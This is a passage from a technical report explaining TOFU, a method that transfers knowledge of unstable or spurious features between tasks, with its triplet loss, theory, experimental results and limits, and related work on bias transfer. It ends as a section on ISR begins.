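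Comparing how common features are in each environment, without using classifiers, can miss an unstable feature. Bao and colleagues give an example from CelebA, a dataset of faces, in which the task is to recognize blond hair and the environments are younger and older people. Women in the data are blond more often than men, so a classifier may use gender as a shortcut. If the share of men is the same in both environments, comparing the faces alone won't reveal that gender is unstable. But the link between gender and blond hair can still differ, since older people more often have white hair, and a classifier's mistakes can reveal that difference. Methods that train a representation to have the same distribution in every environment can also fail here, because the representation could keep gender.

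### The triplet loss

S.3 works on three batches of examples at a time, all from the same environment $E_j$ and all with the same label $y$. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_Z = \max\Big(0,\;\; \big\|\bar f_Z(X_1^{\checkmark}) - \bar f_Z(X_2^{\checkmark})\big\|_2 \;-\; \big\|\bar f_Z(X_1^{\checkmark}) - \bar f_Z(X_3^{\times})\big\|_2 \;+\; \delta\Big)$$

where

- $X_1^{\checkmark}$ and $X_2^{\checkmark}$ are two batches of examples that $f_i$ got right,
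- $X_3^{\times}$ is a batch of examples that $f_i$ got wrong,
- $\bar f_Z(X)$ is the average of the vectors that $f_Z$ produces for the batch $X$,
- $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the ordinary (Euclidean) length of a vector, so each of the two terms is a distance between averages, and
- $\delta$ is a margin, which Bao and colleagues set to 0.3 in all their experiments.

The loss is zero when the wrong answers are at least $\delta$ farther from the first batch than the other right answers are. Training sums this loss over the pairs of environments and the label values.

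For a small example, take batches of five cow photographs, and suppose $f_Z$ returns 1 for grass and 0 for sand. The sorting is imperfect, so the first batch of right answers has five cows on grass, the second has four, and the batch of wrong answers has one. The averages are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. The right answers are 0.2 apart, and the wrong ones are 0.8 from the first batch:

$$\max(0,\; 0.2 - 0.8 + 0.3) = 0$$

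Now suppose $f_Z$ returns 1 when the cow's horns are visible, and this happens in four, three and five of the photographs. The averages are 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, both distances are 0.2, and the loss is 0.3. Training would move $f_Z$ from detecting horns towards detecting grass.

Comparing single photographs would be much noisier. The second batch contains one cow on sand, and the batch of wrong answers contains one on grass. If these two were compared with a cow on grass from the first batch, the distances would be 1 and 0, and the loss would be 1.3, even though $f_Z$ describes the background perfectly. Such exceptions have little effect on an average, as do the cow's pose, the lighting and anything else that is about equally common among right and wrong answers.

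The restriction to one label is just as necessary. If each set had equal numbers of cows and camels, half of the correctly classified images would show grass, and so would half of the misclassified ones. All three averages would be about 0.5, and a perfect description of the background would have a loss of 0.3, no better than a description of the horns.

### Theorem 1

The theoretical support for this loss is Theorem 1 of the transfer paper, whose last part the previous section mentioned. Write $C$ for the stable feature, $Z$ for the unstable one, and $\bar Z(X)$ for the average of $Z$ over a batch $X$. As in the theory of PI, the label $Y$ is 0 or 1, and $f_i$ has learned the true probabilities of its own environment. The theorem also assumes that

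- $Z$ is independent of $C$ given $Y$,
- both labels are equally common within each set of right or wrong answers, and so are the values of $Z$, and
- $\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y;P_i) > \mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y;P_j) > 0$, meaning that the unstable feature has a positive link to the label in both environments and a stronger one in $E_i$.

Take batches of examples from $E_j$ that share a label $y$, two of them from the right answers of $f_i$ and one from its wrong answers. Then, almost surely for large enough batches,

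$$\big\|\bar Z(X_1^{\checkmark}) - \bar Z(X_2^{\checkmark})\big\|_2 \;<\; \big\|\bar Z(X_1^{\checkmark}) - \bar Z(X_3^{\times})\big\|_2$$

The proof starts with PI's theorem, which shows that the covariance between $Z$ and $Y$ is negative among the wrong answers. The covariance in the whole environment is positive, so it must be positive among the right answers.

The next step turns these signs into averages for each label. Let $S_y = \sum_z z\,P(Z=z, Y=y)$. With balanced labels,

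$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(S_1 - S_0)$$

If $Z$ takes the values 0 and 1 equally often, then $S_1 + S_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}$. A positive covariance therefore means $S_1 > \tfrac{1}{4} > S_0$, and a negative one means $S_1 < \tfrac{1}{4} < S_0$. Each label has probability one half, so dividing $S_1$ and $S_0$ by one half gives the average of $Z$ for each label. Among examples with label 1, this average is above one half for the right answers and below one half for the wrong ones. The reverse holds for label 0.

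By the law of large numbers, the two averages over right answers converge to the same number as the batches grow, so the distance between them shrinks to zero. The average over wrong answers converges to a different number, so its distance from the other two does not shrink to zero.

(The intermediate result, Corollary 1, has its two inequalities printed the wrong way round. The directions given here are those in its proof. The theorem is unaffected, because it needs only that the averages differ.)

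### Other features that satisfy the loss

The theorem is about averages over batches and gives no guarantee for any single photograph. It also assumes a two-valued label and doesn't specify how large the batches must be. These restrictions may not matter much in practice. Bao and colleagues trained with batches of 50 and report that the method also identified the bias when the label and the unstable feature had more than two values.

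A more serious limitation is that the theorem proves that the unstable feature satisfies the inequality, but not that other features violate it. The last step of the proof works for any feature whose average differs between right and wrong answers, and this can easily be true of the stable feature.

The example from the previous section meets all the assumptions. Its stable feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and its unstable feature agrees 90% of the time in environment 1 and 80% in environment 2. The figures below, calculated for this report from the paper's definitions, are the rates at which each feature agrees with the label in the probability-weighted sets that the theorem describes.

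| | Unstable, right answers | Unstable, wrong answers | Stable, right answers | Stable, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 on environment 2 | 86% | 31% | 99% | 64% |
| Classifier 2 on environment 1 | 92% | 69% | 99% | 40% |

Theorem 1 covers the first row, where the gap between right and wrong answers is 55 points for the unstable feature and 35 for the stable one. Both features satisfy the inequality. In the second row, from the opposite direction of the same pair, the gap is 22 points for the unstable feature and 60 for the stable one. A network trained on both rows could lower its loss by recording either feature or a mixture. The algorithm itself puts each example wholly in one set, and since both classifiers here follow the stable feature, $f_Z$ would learn only that feature.

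The theory has another gap even when the classifiers do follow the unstable feature. Every triplet holds a single label, so the loss never requires a cow on grass to lie near a camel on grass. A network could therefore return 1 when the background fits the shape of the animal and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose the shape agrees with the label 80% of the time, as in PI's worked example, and the classifier follows the background alone. The background then fits the shape for 80% of the cows the classifier gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. With large batches, the distances within and between these groups are 0 and 0.6, which is enough for a loss of zero. But this network has learned which backgrounds fit cows and camels, and there is no reason to expect that to be useful for sheep.

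Real networks may well learn the simpler solution of recording the background. Running $f_Z$ on a task it was not trained on would test whether they do.

### Tests of recovery

Bao and colleagues made two five-class tasks from MNIST, ODD for classifying the odd digits and EVEN for the even ones. As in Colored MNIST, they added 25% label noise and then coloured each image with one of five colours. The colour agrees with the noisy label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Each environment has between 7,000 and 8,000 images.

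They trained $f_Z$ on ODD, applied it to the images of EVEN, and projected the resulting vectors onto a plane with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The even digits grouped by colour. There would be no reason to expect this if $f_Z$ had learned whether a colour fitted a particular odd digit, so the result is good evidence that it had learned colour itself.

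A projection is hard to score, so they also clustered the target examples by their $f_Z$ vectors, making two clusters for each label value, and compared the clusters with the true values of the unstable feature. They used three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

- Homogeneity is high when each cluster contains only one value of the unstable feature.
- Completeness is high when all the examples with one value are in the same cluster.
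- V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two.

For comparison, they trained a plain triplet baseline, which pulls together source examples with the same label and doesn't use the classifiers' mistakes. They used the digits and the three sets of beer reviews with planted tokens.

| Source → target | TOFU, homogeneity | TOFU, completeness | TOFU, V-measure | Baseline, homogeneity | Baseline, completeness | Baseline, V-measure |
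|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD → EVEN | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| EVEN → ODD | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| LOOK → AROMA | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| LOOK → PALATE | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| AROMA → LOOK | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| AROMA → PALATE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| PALATE → LOOK | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
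| PALATE → AROMA | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

On the beer reviews, TOFU's clusters match the token almost perfectly in every pair. The token is easy to find because it is the same artificial word in the source and the target, but the baseline had the same advantage and often missed it.

The digit scores look lower mainly because two clusters can't separate five colours. At best, one cluster holds the colour that matches the label and the other holds the remaining four. By the standard definition of homogeneity, this would score about 0.70 if the colour matches the label 90% of the time, and 0.64 if it matches 80% of the time. TOFU's 0.67 and 0.68 are therefore close to the maximum, and they suggest that the clustered images had the 90% rate. In the EVEN → ODD pair, the baseline already scored 0.67, so there was almost no room for improvement.

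The baseline did fairly well in four of the eight pairs, with V-measures of 0.78 to 0.80. This makes sense because a network trained on the source labels will often pick up the unstable feature if that feature predicts the labels well. But the baseline does so unreliably. With AROMA as the source, it scored 0.79 on PALATE but only 0.30 on LOOK. TOFU's main advantage in these tests is its consistency. Bao and colleagues released code that runs one transfer for each dataset, including LOOK → AROMA and EVEN → ODD.

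Recovery was much weaker on CelebA, a natural dataset. The source task was to recognize eyeglasses, the target task was to recognize blond hair, and the environments were older and younger people. Bao and colleagues compared the share of men in the two clusters of target faces without blond hair. The shares differed by 14 percentage points with TOFU and by 2 points with EIIL, which infers environments from the target data alone. So $f_Z$ had captured something related to gender, but each cluster still contained many men and many women. A cluster can reflect several hidden attributes, so perhaps we should not expect a perfect split by gender.

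### Label noise, distribution shift and more environments

Mistakes can have causes other than an unstable feature. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover label noise or shifts in the input distribution, and suggest that a theory based on information instead of linear correlation could include them. Their experiments contain both, and they report that the method still worked.

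The evidence on label noise comes from the digit tasks, where 25% of the labels are random. But this noise is unusually harmless because the colour is chosen after the noise and follows the noisy label, so a classifier that relies on colour gets mislabelled digits right as often as any others. Noise added after the colouring would be a harder test. The classifier would then get many mislabelled digits wrong, and these would differ from the digits it gets right in shape as well as colour, so $f_Z$ could learn shape.

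The evidence on distribution shift comes from CelebA, where the source task has 17,955 training images of older people and 63,430 of younger ones, and the two groups differ in much more than the link between hair colour and gender. This is a more realistic test, though it does not show how much of the weak recovery was due to the shift. A shift between the source and target tasks, for example from photographs to drawings, is a different problem. Bao and colleagues propose to address it by training $f_Z$ against a second network that predicts which task an input came from, so that the vectors become comparable across the two tasks, but they did not test this.

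They also did not test more than two source environments, and their reply on this point is about compute. The number of sets grows roughly with the square of the number of environments, but the classifiers in S.1 could share most of their layers, so S.2 would need to run each example through the compute-heavy part of the network only once. S.3 samples from the sets, so it would need no more compute per training step.

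## Using the recovered feature on a new task with one environment

The second half of TOFU trains a classifier for the target task, which has only one environment and no record of the unstable feature. It uses the network $f_Z$ to supply the missing information about that feature.

In one test, Bao and colleagues use photographs of birds over land or water. The source task is to tell 9 species of waterfowl from 9 species of landbird. It has two environments, with 298 and 250 training images, and the correlation between bird and background is 0.36 in one and 0.63 in the other. The target task is to tell 36 species of seabird from 36 species of landbird, with 1,176 training images from a single environment.

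### Steps T.1 and T.2

The target half has two steps:

1. In T.1, run $f_Z$ on the target examples of each label $y$ and sort the resulting vectors into $n_c$ clusters, $C_1^y, \dots, C_{n_c}^y$. The sorting uses k-means, which alternates between assigning each vector to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its vectors.
2. In T.2, train the target classifier with group DRO, using the clusters as the groups.

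At each training step, Bao and colleagues draw a batch from every cluster and reduce the loss of whichever cluster has the highest.

In the seabird data, the correlation between bird and background is 0.39. If birds and backgrounds are balanced, this means that the background fits the bird in about 70% of the images. With perfect clusters, 200 such images would divide like this:

| Cluster | Images | Accuracy of a classifier that follows the background |
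|---|---|---|
| Seabirds over water | 70 | 100% |
| Seabirds over land | 30 | 0% |
| Landbirds over land | 70 | 100% |
| Landbirds over water | 30 | 0% |

The classifier that follows the background is right 70% of the time overall, but it fails completely in two clusters, seabirds over land and landbirds over water. To lower its worst loss, group DRO has to use a feature that also works in those clusters, and the bird itself is the obvious candidate. The oracle, which knows the backgrounds, would use the same clusters as its groups.

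Clustering all the images together, regardless of label, would make this fail. The two clusters would be "water", with 70 seabirds and 30 landbirds, and "land", with 30 seabirds and 70 landbirds. A classifier that follows the background scores 70% in both, so group DRO would not particularly discourage it.

#### How many clusters

Bao and colleagues used two clusters per label in all their main experiments. They chose this number after trying several on ASK2ME, the collection of medical abstracts, where more clusters made the results less variable but hardly more accurate. They point out that one attribute, whether the abstract mentions breast cancer, causes most of the bias there, and they expect more clusters to help when biases are more complicated.

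Two clusters can be enough even for the digits with five colours. Suppose that, for each label, one cluster contains the images with the usual colour for that label and the other contains the rest. If the first cluster gets a fifth of the weight and the second gets four fifths, every colour is equally common for every label, so colour is useless and the best classifier relies on shape alone. Shape is equally reliable in both clusters because the colours were assigned from the noisy labels, so this classifier has the same loss in both. No other weighting can increase its loss, so it is the group DRO solution.

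### Why not reuse the debiased source classifier?

PI can already train a classifier on the source task that ignores the unstable feature. It seems simpler to keep that classifier's internal features and train only a new output layer for the target task.

Bao and colleagues tried this with the coloured digits. A PI classifier for the odd digits scored 70.9% on its own test set, where the colours no longer match the labels, so it had stopped relying on colour. With a new output layer trained on the even digits, it scored 14.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning, which updates the whole network on the target data, gave 11.2%. Ordinary training from scratch gave 12.3%, so the debiased source classifier hardly helped. TOFU scored 69.1% and the oracle 68.7%.

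A classifier can ignore colour in its predictions while still recording it internally. For example, let shape $s$ and colour $c$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose a network has two internal features:

$$h_1 = s + c, \qquad h_2 = s - c$$

Suppose the source classifier has two features, $h_1 = s + c$ and $h_2 = s - c$, where $s$ represents shape and $c$ represents colour. An output layer can add them to get $h_1 + h_2 = 2s$, which depends only on shape, or subtract them to get $h_1 - h_2 = 2c$, which depends only on colour. Group DRO's loss depends only on the source classifier's predictions, so it does not penalise features for containing colour. In the target task, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so a new output layer trained in the ordinary way will rely on colour.

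#### Recent evidence from faces

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, found the same problem without changing the task. They trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of faces in which blond men are rare. A network trained with group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. When they froze its features and trained a new output layer on the original biased data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, about the same as for an ERM network (40.0%). A separate linear classifier predicted gender from the frozen features with 92.5% accuracy. The features therefore still contained information about gender, though Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the original classifier used it.

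Updating the whole network was no better. Ordinary training for 30 more passes over the biased data lowered the group DRO network's worst-group accuracy to 42.6%. Output layers trained on balanced data reached roughly 79% to 84% on the features from every method tested, including ERM. The output layer's training data therefore mattered far more than how the features had been debiased. This supports TOFU's approach of carrying over knowledge of the unstable feature and using it to rebalance the target data.

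#### Removing the feature from the representation

The unstable feature can also be removed from the internal representation. Deng and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between the average features of men and women with the same hair label. Combined with group DRO, the penalty raised the accuracy of the fresh output layer from 40.7% to 64.1% and lowered the accuracy of predicting gender to 72.2%. However, it needs a gender label for each training image.

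The penalty also removed information that other tasks might need. Accuracy in detecting lipstick from the features fell from 88.4% to 67.8%, and accuracy in detecting heavy make-up fell from 85.5% to 70.2%. When Deng and colleagues reused the features to recognize smiling, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6% for group DRO but lowered it for three of the other five training methods.

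*UNMASK* (2026) reports similar drops in performance for language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the debiased models did slightly worse than the ordinary one when applied to sentiment or topic classification without further training. In one set of results for the RoBERTa model, only JTT improved performance, by 3.0 points. LEACE, which erases a chosen feature from the representation, reduced it the most, by 3.6 points.

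TOFU avoids this problem because it uses $f_Z$ only to form groups. The target classifier can still encode the background if that is useful.

#### Biases that the target data lack

In the digit test, the bias was in the target data, and the reused features only made it possible for the new model to learn it. Reused features can also carry a bias from the data they were first trained on. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and trained networks on it. They then adapted the networks to other tasks whose training images had no such squares. The adapted networks still misclassified test images with an added square more often than networks first trained on clean data did. The effect was smaller, but did not disappear, when the whole network was updated during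 adaptation.

They explain this with a linear model. Each training step changes the weights by a multiple of the input $x_i$:

$$\nabla \ell_w(x_i, y_i) = \big(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i\big)\, x_i$$

where $\sigma(w^\top x_i)$ is the predicted probability. The weights can therefore change only in directions that occur in the target inputs. If no target image has a yellow square, the target data never correct the weight on yellow squares.

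Ordinary biases behaved the same way. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. After fine-tuning on photographs without people, the network was still highly sensitive to their presence. Fine-tuning on a dataset free of a bias therefore does not seem to guarantee that the network loses that bias.

When they scattered yellow squares evenly over the classes of the target data, fine-tuning the whole network removed the bias, but training only a new output layer left some of it. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that changing the target data could correct inherited biases. The changes could be relatively small and often caused little loss of performance.

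Fine-tuning may not remove the bias if the new data still contain it. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined a network that classified chest X-rays partly by reading annotations in the corners of the images. It used the annotations on 123 images, and 121 of these were still affected after the whole network was fine-tuned. The annotations still predicted the labels during fine-tuning, so the training loss never penalized their use.

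### Results on twelve transfers

Bao and colleagues tested TOFU on twelve pairs of tasks from four datasets. The unstable feature is a planted colour in the digits and a planted token in the beer reviews. The medical abstracts have two tasks. "Risk" is the earlier task about cancer risk for people with a gene mutation, and "frequency" is recognizing abstracts that are informative about how common such people are. For both, the unstable feature is whether the abstract mentions breast cancer. In the digit and review test sets, the unstable feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time, and in the other test sets it is uncorrelated with the label.

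ERM used only the target data. The transfer methods started from a source classifier trained with PI and either froze its features, fine-tuned them, or trained both tasks together on shared features.

| Source → target | ERM | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Together | TOFU | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd → even digits | 12.3 | 14.4 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 69.1 | 68.7 |
| Even → odd digits | 9.7 | 19.2 | 11.5 | 10.1 | 66.8 | 67.8 |
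| Look → aroma | 55.5 | 31.9 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| Look → palate | 46.9 | 22.8 | 49.3 | 52.8 | 73.8 | 74.0 |
| Aroma → look | 63.9 | 40.1 | 65.2 | 64.0 | 80.9 | 80.1 |
| Aroma → palate | 46.9 | 14.0 | 47.9 | 50.0 | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Palate → look | 63.9 | 40.4 | 64.3 | 63.1 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Palate → aroma | 55.5 | 23.1 | 54.5 | 56.5 | 76.9 | 77.3 |
| Risk → frequency | 79.3 | 71.7 | 79.3 | 71.1 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
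| Frequency → risk | 71.6 | 64.1 | 72.0 | 61.9 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Waterfowl → seabirds | 81.8 | 87.8 | 82.0 | 88.0 | 93.1 | 93.7 |
| Seabirds → waterfowl | 75.1 | 94.6 | 78.2 | 93.5 | 99.0 | 98.9 |
| Average | 55.2 | 43.7 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 79.3 | 79.6 |

TOFU did best in every row among the methods that weren't given the unstable feature, and its average was within 0.3 points of the oracle's. The best alternative, training both tasks together, was only 1.2 points better on average than ignoring the source task.

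The reasons for the failures differ between datasets. In the reviews, frozen features did much worse than ERM, with a low of 14.0% for aroma to palate. A classifier that follows only the token would score 10%. Words that describe how a beer looks are of little use for predicting how it tastes, so the new output layer probably had little to use in the frozen features besides the token. If so, the method failed as much at transferring useful features as at removing the harmful one.

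Frozen features did well on the birds, at 87.8% and 94.6%. The bird networks had already been trained on other photographs, and Bao and colleagues suggest that networks trained from scratch, like those for the digits, are more prone to spurious correlations. The correlation between bird and background was also much weaker than that between digit and colour. Reusing frozen features may be reasonable when the network is well pretrained and the bias is moderate.

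#### Choosing the settings

Part of TOFU's lead comes from how each method's settings were chosen. The validation data had the same bias as the target training data. For TOFU, Bao and colleagues clustered the validation data with $f_Z$ and chose the settings that did best on the worst cluster. For ERM and the transfer methods, they chose settings by average accuracy, which favors models that use the unstable feature.

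They attribute one of TOFU's leads over PI to its better way of choosing settings. Transferred from look to aroma, TOFU scored 75.9% with one biased aroma environment, while PI, trained directly on aroma with two environments, scored about 68%. Being able to choose settings this way is a legitimate advantage of having $f_Z$, since the other methods don't have clusters to use. But as a result, the table does not show how much of the improvement comes from training on the clusters. The choice of settings is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points on the digits, but it could explain a good part of the gaps on the reviews.

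To test whether the quality of the groups matters, Bao and colleagues trained $f_Z$ without restricting each comparison to examples with the same label, and left the rest of TOFU unchanged. Accuracy fell from 69.1% to 19.2% on the even digits, from 73.5% to 50.3% for aroma to palate, and only from 75.9% to 71.4% for look to aroma. Group DRO with arbitrary clusters is therefore not enough for the digits.

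### The test on faces

The experiment on CelebA is closer to a practical problem because the biases were already in the data. The source task was again to predict eyeglasses, and the target task was to predict blond hair. The target training data contained only older people. For each of 38 other attributes, Bao and colleagues divided the test images into four groups by attribute and hair colour and recorded the lowest accuracy among the groups.

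TOFU averaged 84.86% over the 38 attributes. The best of the 15 other methods averaged 66.80%. That method trained a source network to have features with the same means and covariances in both age groups, then fine-tuned it on the target task. EIIL averaged 57.62%, below ERM.

| Attribute | ERM | Best other method on average | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 22.86 | 34.48 | 66.67 |
| Wearing lipstick | 51.32 | 56.06 | 76.32 |
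| Arched eyebrows | 75.43 | 76.07 | 85.66 |
| Black hair | 80.79 | 79.58 | 91.53 |
| Goatee | 0.00 | 79.58 | 91.53 |
| Average of all 38 | 61.01 | 66.80 | 84.86 |

ERM scored exactly 0% for five attributes, including goatees, sideburns and neckties, which suggests that the worst group for each had only a few images, or even just one. Leaving out those five attributes raises ERM's average from 61% to about 70%, while TOFU's stays at about 85%. TOFU's lead shrinks from 24 points to 15, which is still large.

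It is also unclear whether TOFU's gains come mainly from finding hidden attributes. Its two clusters of people without blond hair differed by only 14 percentage points in their share of men, so reweighting the clusters can change the share of men among the non-blond training images by at most 14 points. This is a modest correction, given that nearly all blond people in the dataset are women.

The score for black hair suggests that TOFU's gains may come partly from forming groups within each label, not only from $f_Z$. Presumably almost nobody is labelled as having both black and blond hair, so the worst group for this attribute is probably just all the blond people. ERM recognized 80.79% of them and TOFU 91.53%. TOFU gives blond people their own groups however rare they are, and this alone should help them. Splitting each label into random clusters, with the same rule for choosing settings,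 would show how much $f_Z$ adds. The published comparisons do not include that control.

### What the two tasks must have in common

Transferring an unstable feature relies on three assumptions. The most basic is that the source and target tasks share the bias. Bao and colleagues say that their method does not apply if the biases are completely different. In that case, $f_Z$ would sort the seabirds by something irrelevant, and the target classifier could still use the background.

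The TOFU paper argues that shared biases are common, citing gender bias in several language tasks and geographical bias in several image collections. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) offers some support. It found that a language model's original biases were moderately to strongly correlated with its biases on prompted tasks. For gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation was at least 0.94. But these are biases within one model, while TOFU needs the bias to be present in two datasets, and someone has to judge whether it is from what they know about how the data were collected.

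#### When the feature is a real cause

The method also assumes that the unstable feature does not cause the target label. Suppose the source task is to tell cows from camels, and $f_Z$ has correctly learned to detect grass. If the target task is to tell from a photograph whether an animal has enough to eat, grass is a real cause of the label.

Suppose grass agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, and the animal's visible body condition agrees with it 70% of the time, independently of grass given the label. The best classifier follows grass whenever the two disagree, and is right 90% of the time. TOFU splits both the well-fed and the hungry animals into those on grass and those on sand. A classifier that follows grass scores 0% on the well-fed animals on sand and on the hungry animals on grass. One that follows body condition scores 70% in all four clusters, so group DRO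 selects it. The method therefore loses 20 points of accuracy to protect against a change in how often grass agrees with the label, even though that rate never changes.

TOFU assumes that a feature unstable in the source task is also unstable in the target task. Whether this is true depends on what the labels mean. If it is false, we cannot detect the mistake using target data from only one environment.

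Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, give a real example of this loss with a different method. They trained a model that infers a task from a set of labelled bird images and applies it to a new image, without any change to its weights. In training, the model learned to ignore the background when classifying birds. When they made the background the label and the bird the spurious feature, it still ignored the background, and its accuracy was 54.4% overall and 9.3% in the worst group. Its accuracy reached only 58.5% even when bird and background were uncorrelated in the examples.

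TOFU makes this easier to avoid because it stores what it learned about the feature in a separate network, which the user can leave out. The user doesn't have that option with a model that has learned to ignore a feature.

#### Reading the new inputs correctly

Finally, $f_Z$ must still detect the unstable feature in the target inputs. It was trained only on source images, and grass may look different in drawings or in photographs from another camera. The untested remedy from the previous section, training $f_Z$ against a second network that predicts the task, could make $f_Z$ less accurate if the feature is more common in one task than in the other. Suppose half of the source photographs show grass, but 80% of the target photographs do. An accurate detector would detect grass more often in the target, and the second network could use this difference to predict the task. To prevent that,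 $f_Z$ would have to make errors about grass. The remedy therefore seems safest when the unstable feature is about equally common in both tasks.

### Several source tasks

A single source task may reveal only some of the biases in the target data, so Bao and colleagues extend TOFU to several source tasks. They train classifiers and build partitions separately for each source task, then train one $f_Z$ on the sum of the triplet losses from all of them. The steps on the target task don't change.

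They tested this with three source tasks, each with two digits and two colours:

- 0 or 1, in red and blue
- 2 or 3, in red and green
- 4 or 5, in blue and green

The target task was to tell apart the digits 6, 7 and 8, whose labels were correlated with all three colours.

| Source tasks | TOFU's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Red/blue | 57.3 |
| Red/green | 57.8 |
| Blue/green | 49.8 |
| Red/blue and red/green | 52.9 |
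| Red/blue and blue/green | 53.4 |
| Red/green and blue/green | 53.4 |
| All three | 72.3 |

ERM scored 26.8% and the oracle 72.7%. Adding a second source task did not help, and Bao and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The red/blue and red/green tasks train $f_Z$ to separate red from each of the other two colours. Neither task requires it to separate blue from green, so it can give these two colours the same vector. Every pair of colours has to differ only when all three tasks are used.

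The other methods did not benefit as reliably from more source tasks. With all three source tasks, frozen features averaged 34.1% over five runs (standard deviation 16.4 points) and fine-tuning averaged 40.3% (standard deviation 26.3 points). TOFU's standard deviation was 1.5 points.

This experiment suggests that the source tasks must contrast the values of the unstable feature that must be distinguished in the target task, not just include each value somewhere. This becomes demanding when there are many values, since three colours have three pairs but ten kinds of background would have 45. A real $f_Z$ may well separate some pairs without being trained to, because backgrounds that look different tend to get different vectors, but the results for two source tasks show that this isn't reliable even for colours.

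### Learning to ignore unfamiliar shortcuts

Some later researchers try to transfer a more general skill. They train a model on many tasks with different spurious features, rather than identifying the unstable feature for the target classifier, and hope the model will handle new spurious features.

Harutyunyan and colleagues took this approach after their bird model failed on other tasks. They created many tasks from photographs of 191 categories of plants and animals. Each task had two categories, and in a small share of each category's examples, they replaced some of the image features with those of the other category. The resulting model worked on categories it had not seen, and it did better than ERM and group DRO on the original bird images. On a harder version, with a strong background signal added to the image features, it failed completely, while ERM and group DRO still gave useful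 results. What the model learned seems to have been specific to the kind of spurious feature used in training.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with models that answer questions about images. They collected 124 kinds of misleading correlation from the mistakes of GPT-4o, then a leading model. For instance, a model may answer that it is raining because the image contains an umbrella, even though the sun is visible. They fine-tuned two open models on artificial images of some of these correlations and tested the models on the others. Accuracy rose from 41.6% to 80.0% for a Llama model and from 35.2% to 78.4% for a Qwen model.

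Accuracy on ordinary questions fell at the same time, from 73.4% to 56.8% for Llama and from 81.2% to 67.2% for Qwen. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' usual performance partly depends on shortcuts. The models may also have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which could improve their scores because the answer suggested by the scene is always wrong in the fine-tuning images. Mixing in ordinary questions reduced the loss in accuracy but also reduced the gain on the new correlations. Qwen then scored 64.8% on the new correlations and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

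Other recent methods don't need a source task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, divide the examples of each class into groups, as TOFU does, but combine the groupings from several representations of the same data. They reason that a bias that is hard to see in one representation may be clear in another, and they report better worst-group accuracy on seven benchmarks of images, text, speech and medical scans. Their method is much easier to apply than TOFU because it needs no related task with several environments. However, it uses only inputs and labels, so it must assume that the groups it finds reflect a bias and not something that the classifier should use.

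## Finding unstable directions from means and covariances

Anyone who knows which environment each example came from can also look for unstable features without relying on a classifier's mistakes. In the case where PI failed, the stable feature agreed with the label 95% of the time in both environments, while the unstable one agreed 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. If each feature is coded as +1 or −1 and averaged over the examples with label +1, the stable feature averages 0.9 in both environments, and the unstable one averages 0.8 in the first and 0.6 in the second. This change in the average identifies the unstable feature even though it is the weaker predictor.

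The Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery (ISR) algorithms compare the means or covariances of a class across environments, find the directions in which they differ, and remove those directions before training a classifier (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023).

### The linear Gaussian data model

The theory uses a data model from Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. The label $y$ is +1 with probability $\eta$ and −1 otherwise. Each example has $d_c$ stable features, $z_c$, and $d_s$ unstable features, $z_e$, which follow normal distributions around class means:

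$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\; \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\; \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every environment, but $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ can change. The algorithm doesn't get these features separately. It gets an input $x$ that mixes them:

$$x = A z_c + B z_e$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ are unknown but the same in every environment, and together they form an invertible matrix, so the mixing loses no information. Similar mixing occurs inside a neural network, where there may be no single number that represents the background of a photograph.

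Given the stable features, the log-odds of label +1 are

$$\frac{2\mu_c^\top z_c}{\sigma_c^2} + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

in every environment. The corresponding weight on the unstable features, $2\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$, generally changes. Rosenfeld and colleagues call these features "environmental" and avoid the word "spurious", because a feature that the label causes has a genuine relation to it.

### ISR-Mean

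The simplest algorithm, ISR-Mean, has four steps:

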